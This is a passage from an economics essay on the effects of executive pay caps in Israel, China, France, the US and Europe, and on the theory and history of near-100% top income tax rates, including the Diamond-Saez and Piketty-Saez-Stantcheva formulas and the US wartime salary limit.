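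If even half the effect is real, it is large for a law that covered 6% of listed companies, which together made up over 20% of the stock market's value. In Gabaix and Landier's model, low pay at a minority of companies does little to lower pay elsewhere. A public number may give boards an excuse to refuse raises they previously felt unable to refuse.

### The argument over repeal

Ten years after the law passed, bankers and their regulator want it loosened. Leumi's chief executive, Hanan Friedman, told a conference in September 2026 that several banks had moved their technology work into subsidiaries because they could not hold down salaries at the banks themselves. Friedman has an obvious interest, since the ceiling applies to his own pay. Leumi's shareholders had approved a plan to replace part of his salary with 850,000 options. These were valued at about NIS 1 million when granted but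 could have paid out much more without breaching the ceiling. The bank dropped the plan after the Bank of Israel objected that tying his pay partly to the bank's investment arm could distort his judgment. Calcalist puts his total cost to the bank at NIS 4.4 million, including social contributions.

The banking supervisor, Daniel Hahiashvili, has no such stake and also wants to lift the caps, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'In a year, we will be in a whole new world'* (2026). Shternlicht's *The Senior Executives Who Leave the Bank and Earn Far More Than Its CEO* (2026) describes a growing list of senior bankers who have left for finance and property companies. Both studies of departures ended in 2019, so they would have missed a slow loss of this kind.

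The banks do not look badly damaged so far. They earned NIS 15.7 billion in the first half of 2026, with a return on equity of about 15%. But Hahiashvili attributes those profits to growth in lending, efficiency measures and the large sums that customers keep in accounts paying no interest. Such good conditions could hide weaker management for a long time.

### China's state-owned companies

The evidence from China is less favourable to caps. In 2009 the central government capped the basic salaries of executives at the companies it owns at 5 to 7.5 times the previous year's average wage across all those companies, depending on how difficult each company was to manage. A company could do little to raise its cap by changing its own workforce. Enforcement was also simple, since the state owned the companies and appointed their executives.

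*Restricting CEO Pay Backfires* (Bae, Gong and Tong, 2023) compares these chief executives with those of companies outside the rule. The pay of executives covered by the rule fell significantly and depended less on performance. They spent more of their companies' money on perks and diverted resources to themselves, and the companies' performance fell.

An executive who swaps $100,000 in salary for a company car, travel and entertainment worth the same amount is no worse off, but shareholders can be. They may pay more for the perks than the executive would have, and diverted money is harder to see than a salary. Bebchuk and Fried described this kind of concealment as camouflage, and a cap on visible pay gives executives more reason to use it.

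The fall in performance is hard to attribute to the cap because the government introduced it during a financial crisis, when it was also using state companies to carry out a huge stimulus programme. Those investments could have lowered the companies' profits relative to other companies. The rise in perks is easier to attribute to the cap, since the stimulus does not obviously explain it. China introduced a tighter ceiling in 2015, after which average top pay at central state companies fell from about 12 times workers' wages to 7 or 8 times. Some evidence suggests that performance need not fall when the government restricts perks and self-dealing along with pay.

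Researchers have not reported a similar shift to perks at Israel's banks, perhaps because outside shareholders and strict supervisors watched the banks' spending. How well a cap works therefore probably depends on how closely someone monitors the company's other spending.

### French state companies and rescued banks

François Hollande promised during the 2012 French presidential campaign to limit pay at state-owned companies to 20 times that of the lowest-paid employee. His government instead set a fixed ceiling of €450,000 a year at companies the state controlled, with ministers approving the pay. The ceiling did not apply to companies such as Renault, where the state was only a minority shareholder. It cut the pay of the chief executive of the electricity company EDF by roughly 70%, from about €1.6 million. He stayed until his term ended in 2014, and the head of the defence company Thales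 left to replace him at the capped salary.

So EDF could still recruit an experienced executive at less than a third of the old pay. But running a national electricity company brings prestige and political influence that few private jobs offer, and there have been too few appointments to measure whether lower pay affects performance.

During the bank rescues, the US Congress restricted bonuses at companies that took government money. In 2009 the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set pay for the top 25 people at each of the seven companies that had needed the most help, including Citigroup, Bank of America and General Motors. His first rulings cut cash pay by about 90% and total pay by about half from the year before. He replaced much of the cash with shares that executives had to hold for years.

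Companies could escape the pay limits by repaying the government. Ten large banks returned $68 billion in June 2009. Bank of America returned $45 billion that December, when the limits were complicating its search for a new chief executive. Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu found that banks with highly paid chief executives were more likely to leave the programme early. Avoiding the limits was probably only one of their reasons, since repayment also showed investors that a bank was healthy.

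This makes the American limits a poor test of a permanent cap. The companies still under them in 2010 were too weak to leave, so their later results would look bad whatever they paid their executives. Germany's limit of €500,000 at rescued banks has the same problem. These limits may also have done harm that a general cap would not, if they led banks to refuse help or repay capital they still needed.

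### The European limit on bonuses

The European Union limited bankers' bonuses to the size of their salary, or to twice their salary with shareholders' approval. It did not cap total pay, so banks could comply by raising salaries. For example, if a banker has a salary of €1 million and an expected bonus of €4 million, the bank can keep the total at €5 million under the looser limit by paying a salary of €1.67 million and a bonus of €3.33 million. In a year with no bonuses, this banker would then cost the bank €670,000 more than before.

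Stefano Colonnello and colleagues, whose work Graham Rozen summarises, found that banks responded to the bonus limit by raising fixed pay enough to keep their executives. The banks' risk-adjusted returns worsened. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that bank shares in Britain fell on news of the limit, and that British banks lost more chief executives than comparable companies. Other new pay rules overlapped with the British changes, so the departures are hard to attribute to the limit.

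The different share-price reactions in Britain and Israel make sense if investors cared mainly about cost. Israel's cap lowered the total that shareholders paid, while the European limit mostly converted flexible pay into fixed pay without saving them money. Britain scrapped the limit in 2023, after leaving the EU.

### Votes in Switzerland and California

Switzerland came closest to capping pay at every company. The youth wing of the Social Democrats collected enough signatures for a national vote on the 1:12 initiative, under which nobody at a company could earn more in a month than its lowest-paid worker earned in a year. Supporters argued that pay had lost any connection with work. The ratio of top to bottom pay in Switzerland had risen from 6:1 to 43:1, according to International Business Times.

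The government and business groups warned that companies would move abroad or contract out their low-paid jobs. They also raised concerns about funding for the state pension. Swiss workers and employers pay contributions on the whole salary, but the pension itself has a maximum, so very high salaries help pay for everybody else's pensions. A cap would have reduced those contributions unless companies passed the savings on to other staff.

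A poll in October 2013 put each side at 44%, but on November 24 65% voted against the initiative and it lost in every canton. In March of the same year, 68% of Swiss voters had backed an initiative that gave shareholders a binding vote on executive pay and banned golden handshakes. Voters therefore seem to have objected to the 12-to-1 limit, or to its possible cost, rather than to pay restraint in general.

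A narrower cap, on the pay of health-care executives, qualified for the California ballot in May 2026, but its sponsors withdrew it before the vote. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative even after they have gathered the signatures, so they can use a popular one as leverage in bargaining. In 2014 a health-care workers' union dropped a proposed $450,000 limit on hospital executives' pay as part of a deal with the hospitals. Sponsors can therefore qualify such a proposal for the ballot without firmly intending to enact it.

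### The Mondragon cooperatives

Mondragon, a group of worker-owned cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, has kept pay ratios far below any of these limits for decades. It employs about 70,000 people in manufacturing, retail and finance. Its members vote on the pay scale, and in most of the cooperatives the top manager earns no more than about six times the lowest-paid member. The original limit, in the 1950s, was 3 to 1, but the cooperatives later raised it, partly to keep managers whom other companies were trying to hire.

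Mondragon shows that large industrial companies can operate with narrow pay gaps, but its managers chose to work there. If one in ten capable managers would accept a 6-to-1 limit because they value the cooperative's aims or want to stay near home, Mondragon can fill its posts from that group. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would also apply to the other nine in ten, who might retire early, move abroad or put in less effort.

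Mondragon's workers also own the business and share in its profits, so they may care more about its success than ordinary employees would under the same pay scale. Many people at its foreign subsidiaries are not members, and these arrangements do not cover them. Fagor, an appliance maker and one of Mondragon's best-known cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013 after the Spanish housing market collapsed. Neither that one failure, in a severe recession, nor the survival of the other cooperatives is much evidence about the effects of pay limits.

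### How far this applies to technology companies

Governments imposed these caps where they had unusual power over the company, as its owner, rescuer or licensing authority. A software company can move its headquarters abroad and keep serving the same customers, whereas an Israeli bank that moved would lose its branches and deposits. A private company that doesn't need a bailout also doesn't have to negotiate pay with a minister.

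Shares and options made up only 8% of executive pay on average at the Israeli companies that Abudy and colleagues studied, compared with 79% at the largest American companies. More than half of the Israeli companies granted none. Israel's cap mostly removed cash, whereas a similar law for technology companies would mostly remove equity and could have a larger effect on incentives.

Banks' profits depend heavily on interest rates and regulation, so a somewhat worse manager may make little visible difference for several years. At a young AI company, one decision about what to build could matter much more. Friedman's complaint is the most relevant here. If it is accurate, the Israeli banks moved their technology work to subsidiaries because the law caused them the most difficulty in that area.

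## What a 100% marginal rate does, and when theory supports one

A bank can escape a pay cap by moving its programmers into a subsidiary. That move wouldn't avoid a 100% top income tax, which applies to all of a person's income, no matter which company pays them. The tax would collect very little, but most of its supporters don't expect it to raise much money. They want it to change what companies pay.

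### Why the tax would raise little money

Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million and the government starts taking everything above $1 million. If the company kept paying the full $10 million, the government would collect $9 million a year. But the company would get nothing for that $9 million, since the executive could keep none of it. The board would have strong reason to cut the pay to $1 million, and the executive would have no financial reason to object. The new tax would then raise nothing, and the government would also lose the $3.33 million that today's top federal rate of 37% takes from the $9 million.

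Other taxes might recover part of the loss. A company that could deduct the $9 million would owe $1.89 million more at the 21% corporate rate once it stopped paying the $9 million. But American public companies cannot deduct pay above $1 million for their top executives, so they already pay corporate tax on that money.

The tax would also apply to people who set their own hours. A surgeon who reached the threshold in September would keep nothing from any further work that year. If the surgeon stopped working until January, patients would lose operations. A company that cuts its chief executive's pay, however, may lose no work at all. The case for a 100% rate therefore depends heavily on how many high earners are like the executive.

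Executives who wanted more than the threshold would ask for the excess in other forms. At a 37% rate, an executive would prefer an untaxed perk that costs the company $100 to $100 of salary only if they valued the perk at more than $63. At 100%, they would prefer the perk if they valued it at all. An executive could also take the $10 million in ten yearly instalments of $1 million, most of them after retiring.

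### Where the unpaid money goes

The $9 million would stay in the company, and shareholders would probably get most of it. When Israel capped bankers' pay, the banks' market value rose by roughly what they stood to save. Workers would gain if they had the bargaining power to claim the money, but at a company with 10,000 employees it comes to only $900 each.

Lower prices are less likely. A chief executive's pay does not change the cost of making one more car, so cutting that pay gives the company no immediate reason to charge less. Extra investment is also doubtful at a large company that can already borrow for any project it expects to be profitable, though a small company short of cash might invest more.

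Wealthy shareholders would face the 100% rate on their dividends. They would prefer the company to keep its profits and let the share price rise, because income tax usually applies to such gains only when the owner sells. Executives and directors would then control more money, even though they could not keep it as personal income.

### The rate that raises the most revenue

Economists have a standard formula for the top tax rate that collects the most money. It balances the extra tax on income people still report against the tax lost on income they stop reporting. Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000 and the people in it earn $1.2 million on average, roughly the figures for the top 1% of American taxpayers in 2007. Raising the top rate by one percentage point would then collect an extra $8,000 per person on average, if nobody changed their behaviour.

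How much people do change is the elasticity of taxable income, *e*, the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax changes by 1%. At a rate of 90%, people keep 10%, so another point of tax removes a tenth of what they keep. At 42.5%, it removes less than a fiftieth. The same increase in the rate therefore costs more income the higher the rate already is. With *e* at 0.25, and average income held at $1.2 million for simplicity:

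| Top rate before the increase | Extra tax if income stays the same | Fall in reported income | Tax lost on that income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | $8,000 | $5,200 | $2,200 |
| 73% | $8,000 | $11,100 | $8,100 |
| 90% | $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 |

Revenue peaks where the gain equals the loss. Writing *z* for average income in the bracket, *k* for the threshold and *τ* for the tax rate, that happens when:

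*z − k = τ × e × z / (1 − τ)*

The shape of the income distribution enters through *a*, which equals *z / (z − k)*. It is 1.5 in this example, because $1.2 million divided by $800,000 is 1.5. A higher *a* means a thinner top tail, with fewer people far above the threshold. Rearranging gives:

*τ = 1 / (1 + a × e)*

With *a* at 1.5 and *e* at 0.25, the revenue-maximising rate is 73%. TaxProf Blog's *Should the Top Marginal Income Tax Rate Be 73 Percent?* notes that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez made this figure well known in 2011, with a range from 54% to 80%. The range comes from Jonathan Gruber and Saez, who estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for taxable income, which gives 54%, and 0.17 for income before deductions, which gives 80%. A government that allowed fewer deductions could therefore set a higher rate.

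The 73% rate includes all taxes on an extra dollar of income, including state, payroll and sales taxes, so the federal income tax rate alone would be lower. The formula also gives no weight to what top earners lose. If society valued their extra dollar half as much as an average person's, the best rate would drop to 57%.

Automation can raise the revenue-maximising rate by making the top tail fatter. In the simulation by Moll and colleagues, automation since 1980 lowers *a* from about 1.85 to 1.54. With *e* at 0.25, this raises the rate from 68% to 72%.

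This formula gives a 100% rate only if *e* is zero, meaning that people would report just as much income even if they could keep none of it. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary tax changes, which provide little evidence about how people would respond to a 100% rate.

### When part of the response is bargaining

Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, argue that the effect of a tax depends on why reported income falls. People may do less useful work, move income into forms that are taxed less, or put less effort into bargaining for pay. Their example of bargaining is a professor who spends weeks getting an offer from another university just to get a raise at home. If the professor's teaching and writing don't improve, the raise comes at someone else's expense. A higher tax rate makes seeking such a raise less worthwhile.

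If the government closes the routes for avoidance, only real work and bargaining remain, and the formula becomes:

*τ = (1 + a × b) / (1 + a × e)*

Here *b* is the part of the elasticity that comes from bargaining, which Piketty and colleagues call *e₃*. Their preferred estimates are a total elasticity of 0.5, with 0.3 from bargaining and 0.2 from real work. With *a* at 1.5, this gives 1.45/1.75, or 83%.

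The same taxpayer with $1.2 million shows why the rate is so high. At 83%, one more point of tax lowers reported income by $35,000, which costs the government $29,000 in revenue. But $21,000 of the $35,000 was bargained pay, which now goes to other people. That $21,000 plus the $8,000 of extra tax equals the $29,000 lost.

The division of the response matters more than its size. With *a* at 1.5 and a total elasticity of 0.5:

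| Real work | Avoidance | Bargaining | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.3, taxed at 20% in its new form | 0 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

A 100% rate is best only in the last row, which assumes that people at the top would do just as much useful work if they kept none of their additional income. A real-work elasticity of just 0.1 lowers the best rate to 91%. The formula therefore supports very high rates under some plausible assumptions, but 100% only under an extreme one.

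The rate that collects the most from top earners is still 57%. Raising it to 83% reduces the tax they pay, and the justification is that top earners then bargain for less pay, which benefits everyone else by more than the lost tax. The model assumes those gains are spread evenly across the population. Piketty and colleagues concede that the best rate is lower if the money would otherwise have gone to people with high incomes. This qualification is serious because shareholders would probably get most of the money, and rich households own most of the shares.

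The formula can also support much lower rates. If top earners receive less than they contribute, taxing them discourages work that partly benefits others. Piketty and colleagues give an example in which executives receive half of what they produce, *a* is 2, and the elasticity is 0.25 and comes entirely from changes in real work. The best rate is then 33%, compared with 67% if executives received everything they produced.

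### Evidence from 18 countries

Piketty and colleagues compared 18 rich countries between the late 1970s and 2004–2008 to estimate how much of the response is bargaining. Countries that cut their top tax rates most generally had the largest increases in the top 1%'s share of income, and no country had a large increase without a large tax cut. They estimated a total elasticity of about 0.5, but it was around 1 in the United States and only about 0.2 in Japan, Sweden and Italy, all of which also cut their rates sharply.

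If the tax cuts had led top earners to produce more, those countries' economies should have grown faster. Piketty and colleagues found no such link, and concluded that the real-work elasticity was at most 0.2. Avoidance did not seem to explain the rest of the rise in top incomes. In the United States, the top 1%'s share of income rose about as much with capital gains included as without them, and capital gains had been the main form in which high earners received lightly taxed income.

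The growth comparison is weaker than it looks. Suppose the real-work elasticity were 0.5 and a country doubled the share of income that top earners keep. Their output would rise by 41%, and because they receive about a tenth of national income, GDP would rise by about 4% over three decades, or 0.14% a year. Oil shocks and many other events affect growth more than that, so they could easily hide such a small difference in a sample of 18 countries.

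Piketty and colleagues also acknowledge that governments may have cut taxes because they expected slow growth, which would make the cuts look less effective than they were. Changing attitudes to inequality could have lowered tax rates and raised top pay without one causing the other.

Evidence from executive pay is more direct. In the journal version of the paper, Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) report that American chief executives received more pay for luck when top tax rates were low. Pay for luck is plausibly rent, so the finding is consistent with lower taxes making executives bargain harder. The finding doesn't show that bargaining accounts for three-fifths of the response among all top earners, who also include doctors, lawyers and business owners.

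### Critics and newer estimates

Aparna Mathur, Sita Slavov and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed the 73% figure in 2012. Such figures rely on studies that mostly measure what people do within a few years of a tax change. These studies miss students who decide against long medical training and engineers who never start a company.

*Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) lists estimates of the elasticity from −1.3 to 3, with many near 0.5 and several later ones between 0.6 and 1.4. With *a* at 1.5, those later estimates would put the revenue-maximising rate between 32% and 53%, though not all of them are specific to top earners.

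Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, use people's reactions to lottery winnings to separate two effects of a tax: it makes extra work less rewarding, but it also leaves people poorer, which may make them work more. For high earners, they find an elasticity of about 0.45 for the first effect alone and 0.3 for both together, and they conclude that cutting top rates would raise revenue. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *The Laffer Curve and Limits to Class Warfare Tax Policy, Part II* quotes what appears to be the same study as putting the best rate at 40% at most, or about 27% after accounting for consumption taxes.

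Those rates do not carry over directly to the United States. With the US value of *a*, 1.5, an elasticity of 0.45 gives a rate of 60%. The same elasticity gives 40% only if *a* is about 3.3, which means a much thinner top tail.

Mitchell (2026), in *Exciting New Research on the Laffer Curve*, reports that Rachel Moore, Brandon Pecoraro and David Splinter, economists at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, find that the top US rate is already very close to the revenue-maximising rate. A City Journal commentary, apparently on the same research, says that raising the top rate from 37% to 45% would increase federal income tax revenue by only about 1%. The model includes income that people move into companies, so the small gain partly reflects the rest of the tax code.

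That shift can be large. De Rosa, Leites and Rueda find an elasticity of 0.77 among top earners after a 2012 tax reform in Uruguay, and many of those who stopped reporting personal labour income moved it into the corporate tax base. Taxing personal labour income and corporate income more equally would make this less attractive.

In *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Dufour, Michaud and Smart find that people with higher incomes respond more to top-rate changes because the changes are more visible to them, not because they are more willing to substitute away from taxable income. A 100% rate would be about as visible as a tax can be, so people could respond more than estimates from smaller reforms suggest.

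None of this research rules out a high rate on bargaining grounds. An elasticity of 0.77 would be a strong argument against high rates if it came entirely from reduced work, but no argument against them if it came entirely from bargaining. Newer studies have done more to improve estimates of the total elasticity than to establish how much comes from each source.

### Limitarianism and political power

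Some arguments for a maximum income do not depend on revenue. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term limitarianism for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. In *Limitarianism* (2024), Robeyns suggests a political limit of roughly 10 million dollars, euros or pounds per person in a country with good public services, and a personal ethical limit of about 1 million.

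These are limits on wealth, and a maximum income would enforce them only loosely. Someone who kept $700,000 a year and saved all of it would have more than $10 million after 15 years, and people who were already rich could keep their fortunes.

Robeyns argues, among other things, that money beyond what a person needs to live a full life does them little good and could meet other people's urgent needs. This argument supports the rate that raises the most money, not a 100% rate, because a tax that raises nothing cannot fund those needs. A 100% rate might still help if employers stopped paying very high salaries and used the money to raise poor workers' wages.

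Robeyns's democratic argument fits a 100% rate better. Rich people can turn money into political influence by paying for campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers, so large fortunes undermine political equality even if their owners earned them fairly. A limit would serve this purpose even if it raised no revenue. Pizzigati makes a similar case in an interview with Mark Engler. He adds that workers' living standards rose most when societies acted against concentrated wealth, though those periods also differed in many other ways.

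Great wealth buys political influence, as Sergey Brin's spending against California's billionaire tax showed. But Brin's fortune is mainly shares he acquired long ago, which a 100% income tax would not remove. The tax might even discourage founders from selling shares, which would leave them in control of their companies for longer. Limits on political spending would address the problem more directly, though American courts have struck down many of them.

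In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that private fortunes protect democracy because unpopular movements need only a few rich backers to get started. He gave Friedrich Engels's support for Karl Marx as an example. Without such patrons, dissenters would depend more on the government or on large organisations. This is a better argument for having many moderately rich people than for having a few with hundreds of billions of dollars.

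### Liberty and innovation

The best-known liberty objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a society with whatever distribution of money the reader considers fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks what could be unjust about the result if everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. To maintain a maximum, the state would have to keep interfering with such choices.

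The example fits an athlete better than a chief executive whose board may not bargain hard over pay. A defender of limits can also reply that fairness is not the only issue, because a fortune brings political influence that affects people who never bought a ticket. But a 100% tax treats Chamberlain and the executive alike, so anyone who accepts Nozick's argument in even some cases has a reason to prefer a lower rate.

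The innovation objection matters most for automation. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created and that consumers got nearly all the rest. If that is typical, successful innovators resemble the underpaid executives in the model by Piketty and colleagues. In 2022, Charles Jones added the creation of new ideas to the top-rate formula and found that this substantially lowers the best rate, because slower innovation reduces everyone's income.

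Not every large technology fortune reflects an equally large contribution. A company may earn its profits by keeping rivals out, and another inventor might have had the same idea a year later. A founder might work just as hard for $50 million as for $50 billion. But venture investors and early employees accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of a very large gain, and a 100% rate would remove most of that gain if it covered profits on shares. A government could exempt such profits to protect innovation, but that would exempt much of the money people make from automation.

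### Linking the threshold to the minimum wage

In the Engler interview, Pizzigati suggests starting the 100% rate at 25 times the minimum wage. Someone who works 2,080 hours a year at the federal minimum of $7.25 earns $15,080, so the threshold would be $377,000. Each $1 increase in the hourly minimum would raise the threshold by $52,000.

The tax would reach well beyond chief executives. Its $377,000 threshold falls between the cutoffs for the top 5% of American tax returns (about $262,000 in 2022) and the top 1% (about $663,000), so the tax would apply to more than 1% of returns, including those of many doctors and small-business owners. Because the threshold is linked to the federal minimum wage, which Congress last raised in 2009, it would have stayed at $377,000 since then while prices rose by about half.

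Pizzigati expects the link to help high rates last, because the rich would gain from a higher minimum wage and lower-paid workers would have a reason to defend the tax. He also expects support from people who earn somewhat more than the minimum, because their pay tends to rise with it. His worked example uses a milder rate, 70% on income above 100 times the minimum, or about $1.5 million. He accepts that the link guarantees nothing and that wealthy opponents would still fight the tax.

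The incentives for the rich are weaker than this suggests. Suppose an executive could command $10 million without the 100% rate, and other income faces a 37% tax. The executive's possible gains would be:

| Change in the law | New threshold | Extra income after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage rises by $1 | $429,000 | $33,000 |
| Minimum wage doubles to $14.50 | $754,000 | $238,000 |
| Multiple rises from 25 to 50 | $754,000 | $238,000 |
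| Congress repeals the 100% rate | None | $6.1 million |

Repeal is worth about 25 times as much to this executive as doubling the minimum wage. Even an executive who thought repeal was impossible would do better to lobby for raising the multiple to 50, which brings the same personal gain without increasing the company's wage bill. The link gives rich people some reason to support low-paid workers, but a much stronger reason to oppose the tax.

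Its effect on other voters might matter more. Only about 1% of American workers paid by the hour earn the federal minimum wage or less, partly because many states set a higher minimum, so few people have a direct stake. Unions and campaigners for higher wages could still treat the tax as part of their cause, which would give it organised defenders.

Israel's cap on bankers' pay also rises with pay at the bottom. Banks there may have raised their lowest wages because of it, but bankers have publicly campaigned to loosen the cap, not to raise the minimum wage. This is only one case and a rough comparison, since it involves a pay cap instead of a tax, but it does not support the idea that linking top incomes to low pay turns opponents into allies.

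If the threshold for the 100% rate were tied to the minimum wage, a company could not raise it by automating its low-paid jobs, as with a similarly tied pay cap. But if this link persuaded the rich to support a higher minimum wage, and the wage rose, low-paid workers would become more expensive relative to machines, and some companies would automate sooner.

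## What happened when top tax rates came close to 100%

No government seems to have kept an intentional 100% top rate on ordinary income for long, so most of the evidence comes from somewhat lower rates. The United States has the longest record, with a top federal rate that stayed above 80% from 1942 to 1963. President Roosevelt tried to raise it to 100% during the war.

### Roosevelt's $25,000 limit

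In *President Franklin D. Roosevelt's Message to Congress* (1942), Roosevelt presented the $25,000 ceiling on after-tax income as part of a plan to hold down prices. That is about $500,000 today, and he acknowledged that few people earned enough to be affected. He also asked Congress to tax the interest on state and local government bonds, since its exemption would have let rich investors escape the ceiling.

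Congress raised the top rate to 88% instead. But in October 1942 it also passed a law that let the president adjust salaries to correct "gross inequities". Later that month, the administration used this power to forbid salaries that left more than $25,000 after federal income tax. Before tax, the limit was about $67,200, or 112 times the $600 a year the army paid a draftee.

The order did not cover investment income, so a manager with a salary of $500,000 would have lost most of it, while an heir with the same amount in dividends would have lost nothing. In February 1943 Roosevelt offered to cancel the order if Congress put a special tax on all income above $25,000, according to *American Supertax* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle. He wanted a rate of 100% but would have accepted rates that started at 50% and rose to 90%.

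Congress refused the tax and cancelled the order anyway. It attached the repeal to a bill raising the federal debt limit, although Roosevelt, in *Letter Against a Repeal of the $25,000 Net Salary Limitation* (1943), had asked for a bill without unrelated amendments. A veto would have been risky during the war because the Treasury expected to have only about $6 billion of borrowing room left by the end of March (Senate Finance Committee, *Public Debt Act of 1943*, 1943), and the year's deficit was $57 billion.

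The House passed its version by 268 votes to 131. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Rebuff to President* (1943) reports that the New York Times saw the vote as punishment for the president's taking over Congress's power to make laws. Some members may therefore have objected more to the order than to the limit, but Congress also had ten months to pass the limit itself.

The U.S. Congress's *Public Debt Act of 1943* became law on April 11 without Roosevelt's signature and backdated its repeal of the salary limit to October 2, 1942. The limit had lasted less than six months, too short to show how companies would have adapted. The government could still restrict raises, but it could no longer cut a salary below its highest level between January and mid-September 1942.

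### Who paid the 91% rate

Congress came closest to 100% in 1944, when it set a rate of 94% on income above $200,000, about $3.7 million in today's money. The top rate fell to 82% after the war, rose again during the Korean War and was 91% from 1954 to 1963.

In 1963, when the top US income tax rate was 91%, only 501 of 64 million tax returns had income taxed at that rate, according to *Income Tax Paid at Each Tax Rate, 1958–2009* (Baneman and Nunns, 2012). The bracket brought in $62 million, just over 0.1% of all income tax, which implies that about $68 million of income was taxed at 91%. A 100% rate would have raised only about $6 million more, even if nobody had reacted to it.

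The 91% rate also started far above what most chief executives earned. Kasprak's *Some Historical Tax Stats* puts the 1960 threshold at $200,000 for a single person and $400,000 for a married couple. With a pay ratio of about 21 to 1, the average chief executive of a large company earned roughly $110,000 in the early 1960s. A married executive with that income faced a marginal rate of a little over 70%, so the period is better evidence about the effects of a 70% rate on executives than of a 91% rate.

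The brackets below the top one mattered much more for revenue. Of the 24 brackets, 19 had rates above 35%, and Baneman and Nunns calculate that income in those 19 faced an average rate of 48.8% before 1982. Applying that average rate to the top bracket in 2007 would have raised income tax revenue by $77 billion, or 6.7%, assuming an elasticity of taxable income of 0.25.

How much top earners paid overall depends on which taxes and what income one counts:

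| Taxes and income counted | Group | Then | More recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax, as a share of reported income | Top 0.01% | About 50% (1945) | About 25% (2015) |
| Personal income tax, as a share of reported income | Top 1% | About 40% (1945) | About 25% (2015) |
| Income tax, as a share of a broader measure of income | Top 0.1% | 21.0% (1950s) | 20.7% (2014) |
| All taxes, first estimate | Top 1% | 42% (1950s) | 36.4% (mid-2010s) |
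| All taxes, second estimate | Top 1% | 38% (1960) | 42% (2019) |

The first two rows come from the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. They start in 1945, when wartime taxes were at their peak, and average rates at the top fell over the next 20 years. The third row comes from the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes. Its measure of income includes profits that companies kept, which did not appear on their owners' tax returns.

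The first estimate for all taxes, which Steinbaum (2017) discusses in *Effective Progressive Tax Rates in the 1950s*, uses data from Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The second is from Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*. In their figures for 1960, federal individual income tax made up only a third of the taxes the top 1% paid. Corporate tax made up another third, and state and local taxes made up the rest.

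The two teams disagree about who receives income that does not appear on tax returns. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on Auten and Splinter's paper, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) object that Auten and Splinter assign untaxed partnership income to owners of much smaller businesses. If they are right, Auten and Splinter understate recent top incomes and so overstate the recent tax rate. But neither team estimates an average rate near 91% for the top 1%.

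Steinbaum argues that these averages miss the main effect of the 91% rate. If high rates stopped companies from paying very large salaries, the people who would have paid close to 91% never appeared in the data. Auten and Splinter estimate that the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income rose from 10.3% in 1960 to 13.8% in 2019, even including profits that companies kept. Piketty and Saez's team finds a much larger increase. The smaller share in 1960 is consistent with Steinbaum's argument, but it could also have had other causes.

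### What happened to executives' pay

*Executive Compensation* (Frydman and Saks, 2010) found that executives' pay stayed almost flat from the late 1940s to the 1970s while companies grew. High tax rates could explain this, since an executive who keeps less than 30 cents of an extra dollar has little reason to fight for it.

Pay had already fallen during the war, and economists disagree about why. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) reviews the argument. Piketty and Saez emphasise the government's wartime controls on executive pay. Frydman and her co-authors give more weight to unions and to lower pay at the largest companies. Taxes rose at the same time as these changes, so it is hard to measure the effect of each.

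Tax rates alone do not easily explain when the pay ratio rose. The top rate fell to 70% in 1965, and from 1972 the federal income tax took no more than 50% of an extra dollar of salary. Yet the Economic Policy Institute's pay ratio rose only about 50% between 1965 and 1978. It rose fastest in the 1990s, even though Congress raised the top rate to 39.6% in 1993.

Frydman and Raven Molloy (formerly Saks) tested the link between tax rates and executive pay more directly in 2011. They followed executives from 1946 to 2005 and found that pay responded little in the short run when an executive's tax rate changed. Taxes might still have affected pay slowly, by changing what boards and executives considered normal. That explanation is hard to test because a study of year-to-year changes would miss such a slow effect.

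The economy grew by just over 4% a year in the 1950s. *Soak-the-Rich Republicans?* points out that the Korean War raised this average, that the decade had two recessions, and that tax preferences kept actual rates well below the official ones. Growth at that pace shows that a 91% official rate, with all its exceptions, did not prevent a strong economy, but it is much weaker evidence about a 100% rate without exceptions.

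### Sweden and Britain in the 1970s

Sweden's marginal tax rates accidentally went above 100% for some self-employed people, because they paid both income tax and the social contributions that an employer would normally pay. Astrid Lindgren, the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, learned that her marginal rate was 102%, which meant that earning another 100 kronor in royalties left her 2 kronor poorer. She then published a satirical fairy tale in the newspaper Expressen in March 1976.

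Finance minister Gunnar Sträng mocked Lindgren's arithmetic, but it was correct. The Social Democrats lost power that September after more than 40 years, though nuclear energy was also a major issue in the election. Lindgren stayed in Sweden and published another successful novel in 1981. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, had left in 1973, but Sweden's wealth and inheritance taxes, as well as its income tax, gave him reasons to leave. Neither case is good evidence of how most people would respond to such high tax rates.

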